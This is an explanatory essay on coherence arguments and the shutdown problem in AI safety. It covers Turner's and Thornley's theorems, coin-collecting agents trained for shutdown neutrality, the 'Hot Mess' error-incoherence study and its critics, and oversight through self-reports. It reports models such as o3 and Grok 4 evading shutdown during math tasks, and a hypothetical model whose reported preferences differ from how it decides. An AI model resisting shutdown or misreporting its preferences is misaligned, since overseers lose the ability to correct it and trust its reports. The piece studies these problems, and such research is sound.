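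Ngo is right that nobody has a general method for finding an agent's real preferences, as the problem of separating goals from biases also shows. But Grace's argument doesn't require a complete definition of preferences. We can tell that the couple in the second car disagree without a theory of what desires are. Her argument is weaker when applied to a language model, because we don't know whether the model contains anything like two conflicting aims.

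Shah and Grace agree on more than it first seemed. Shah accepts that an agent that already cares about something, even weakly, may come to pursue it more consistently, but he doubts that intelligence alone guarantees that an agent will care about anything. Grace agrees that the pressure toward coherence probably doesn't affect a system with no goals at all.

### When coherence is evidence

A result by Alex Turner helps explain when we can predict something about an agent's choices from knowing that its preferences are coherent. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between B and C. There are six strict rankings of the three outcomes, and A comes first in only two of them. If we know only that the agent has a coherent ranking, and consider all six equally likely, the chance that it would rather stay on is two-thirds. If staying on gave it a choice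 of nine outcomes, the chance would be 90%.

Turner had already proved theorems of this kind for utility functions. He starts with one utility function and reassigns its values among the outcomes in every possible way. In the situations his theorems cover, most of the resulting functions favor keeping options open. Coherent preferences correspond to utility functions, so most of them favor keeping options open too. Learning that an agent has coherent preferences over such outcomes is therefore some evidence that it will avoid being switched off.

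But the evidence disappears if the outcomes are complete histories of what the agent does and observes. Twitching left then leads to as many possible histories as twitching right, so counting them favors neither. Both sides of the earlier dispute were therefore partly right, because coherence is informative about an agent only if we can assume it cares about certain kinds of outcomes rather than any detail of its history.

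The counting is also a weak guide to the AI systems that developers build, because training doesn't pick goals at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection to a related argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, however that goal would make it behave in new situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one.

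Several premises therefore remain in dispute: whether capable AI systems will care about outcomes at all, how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and how likely their goals are to be bad. Thorstad objects that the usual argument for self-preservation covers only one goal at a time, though an agent may have many. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. An agent that would benefit from staying switched on might still care more about what people want.

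### Why we might want coherence, and why we might not

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to choose suppliers. If the agent always makes the same trade-off between price and speed, the company can predict how the agent will respond to a new offer. A supplier also can't lead the agent through a series of contracts that ends with the original contract at a higher price.

But if the agent gives no weight to the safety of the suppliers' workers, coherence only makes it disregard their safety more reliably. An agent that sometimes cared about safety and sometimes didn't would be harder to predict and easier to exploit, but might do less harm. So whether we should want a more coherent agent depends partly on its goals.

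How incoherence affects an agent's safety may depend partly on which axiom the agent violates. Circular preferences could make an agent waste money without making it any safer. Thornley, who disputes that coherence theorems exist, proposes using violations of completeness to make agents safer.

### Agents that don't resist shutdown

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursues its goals well. Thorstad sets out a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is difficult. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it reasons backward from later choices, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with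 the button unpressed, and will try to press the button if it prefers what would happen afterward.

Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would rather collect 11 coins than 10 in a long run, but it has no preference between either of these and collecting 4 coins in a short run. This lack of preference has to be a preferential gap, which remains when the long run offers an extra coin, rather than indifference. If the agent were indifferent between 4 coins in a short run and 10 in a long one, and its preferences were transitive, an eleventh coin would make it prefer the long run and give it a reason to stay on.

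Here is how this might stop an agent from resisting. Suppose it can spend one coin on blocking the button, which would reduce the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%:

| | Coins if it shuts down early | Coins if it keeps running | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 4 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Pays to block the button | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximizes its average number of coins blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent would leave the button alone, because doing so earns it 4 coins instead of 3 if the run is short, and 10 instead of 9 if the run is long. For this to work, the agent must also ignore how its choice changes the odds of a short or long run. An agent could have no preference between definite runs of different lengths and still take those odds into account.

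Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents along these lines. As Thorstad describes it, each agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the run longer. The reward encourages the agent to vary the length of its runs. The researchers then score the agent on two measures:

- *Neutrality* is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if they are equally likely and 0 if the agent always ends up with the same one.
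- *Usefulness* compares the coins that the agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a run of that length.

The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. This shows that agents can learn the pattern in a small artificial world, but not that a language model working on a long project would. The agents still extended their runs about half the time, so the hope that they wouldn't resist shutdown depends on resistance having some downside for them, as in the table.

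### What the proposal might cost

Thorstad mainly objects that such an agent would be much less useful in the ordinary sense. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short run and 9 in a long one. If it picks each length half the time, it averages 5 coins, while an agent that always extends the run gets 9. Both score perfectly on Usefulness because each collects every coin available in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. With two possible lengths, the agent loses at most half of the coins it could have collected, but with more lengths it can lose a larger share.

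Thorstad compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they will be richer for it whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent in the table makes the same mistake about the button, if it is a mistake. The comparison is apt, but ignoring how its choices affect the odds also makes this agent safe. The difficulty is getting the agent to do this only for shutdown, since we might want a delivery robot to spend time recharging so that it can keep working.

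Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. An agent that was asked would learn that people think something terrible may happen if it continues. If it cares what people want, it might then prefer to shut down, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

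Some evidence supports him. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. A team at Google DeepMind stopped the resistance entirely in three leading models by explaining how to let the shutdown go ahead. Much of the original behavior may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But following a clear instruction during a math exercise is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when it has a lot to gain by disobeying.

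The agent might also lose the gaps in its preferences. Even if money pumps give it no reason to fill them, a developer who judges agents by their total number of coins would have a reason to train the gaps away.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives gaps a role, but treats shutdown as part of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences. The human tells the robot what they prefer and whether they want it to shut down, and the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. The paper rejects two of the axioms, completeness and continuity, as requirements for safe AI. Incomplete preferences violate completeness, and non-Archimedean utilities violate continuity by allowing some things to matter more than any amount of something else. A robot with such utilities could put obeying a shutdown command above any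 amount of ordinary work.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject expected utility theory as the standard for AI systems. They argue that rational agents needn't follow it and that it doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They would instead judge an AI system by norms suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those norms. This is a better account of what we want from an assistant, since a coherent one could still be cruel. But coherence would still be useful in many roles. For example, an assistant that kept paying to swap flights until it was back on the original one would be doing its job badly by almost any norm.

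### Will failures be consistent?

The original argument imagines an AI system that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether failures will instead be erratic. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

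They used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tests. In the summer of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the models' reasoning or, on programming tasks, with the number of actions they took.

Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had higher error-incoherence. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was weaker.

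Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

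Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If bias contributes 1 to a model's error and variance contributes 9, averaging nine independent answers reduces the variance to 1, and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues found the expected drop in variance when they averaged o4-mini's answers. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

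They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their summary gives the example of an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal their developers trained into them.

### What critics of the study say

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the measure reveals little about dangerous goals. A model that rarely makes mistakes could have very high error-incoherence if those mistakes were random, and a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would have none. RobertM also notes that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. And a model hiding bad intentions would try to do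 well on the tests, so its errors wouldn't show those intentions.

The research team accepted in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The original paper used "incoherence" on its own, and the revised version uses "error-incoherence".

A commenter defended the study's relevance by arguing that if AI systems become good at achieving goals before they learn the right ones, they should fail consistently, because they would be competently pursuing the wrong goals. Erratic failures would then be some evidence against that scenario. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the tests mostly measured whether models could find a known right answer, not what they would pursue on their own.

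*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result that models' answers vary more when they reason for longer. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two answers to a question seem plausible, while a longer one can support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The correlation would still hold, and people who rely on models for long tasks should still expect erratic failures. But this explanation would undermine the claim that something about the models makes them lose track of their goals.

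### Two meanings of incoherence

Error-incoherence differs from violating the axioms because measuring it requires a right answer, which the axioms don't supply. An agent with circular preferences violates the axioms, but it might still make the same choices every time. If we scored those choices against someone else's ranking, the agent's error-incoherence would be 0.

Error-incoherence is also the *share* of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a larger model reduces bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1. Its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

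The study therefore doesn't have to conflict with the evidence that more capable models make more transitive choices. But the two could be related, because random variation in choices can produce cycles. Most of the transitivity tests asked for a quick choice between two options. If long reasoning made models' *preferences* less stable, their choices in the middle of a long project might be less transitive than those tests suggest. Researchers could check this by offering the same pairs of options before, during and after a long task.

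### What overseers need from self-descriptions

The people who oversee an AI agent can test only some of its choices. If it could describe its preferences accurately, they could predict what it would do in situations they haven't tested, and correct a bad trade-off before it did any harm. They could also look for features of its preferences that a forced choice hides. For example, an agent might report that it has no preference between finishing a project and being switched off, and that it would still have none if the project became slightly more valuable. This would suggest that it has the kind of gap Thornley wants.

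Accurate self-knowledge would also help the agent detect its own incoherence, which is the first condition AI Impacts lists for reform. That is welcome if the agent's goals are good, but if they aren't, it might use what it learns to pursue them more effectively. Overseers would therefore want to see its reports before it acts on them.

Overseers could be worse off with coherent but wrong reports than with no reports. The model described earlier reports treating a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm but decides as if the ratio were four. If its hospital wants a ratio of ten, the model's answers agree with the hospital's policy as well as with one another, so nobody checks its decisions, and it goes on clearing patients whom the hospital would want it to flag. Answers that varied from day to day would have given the staff a reason to check.
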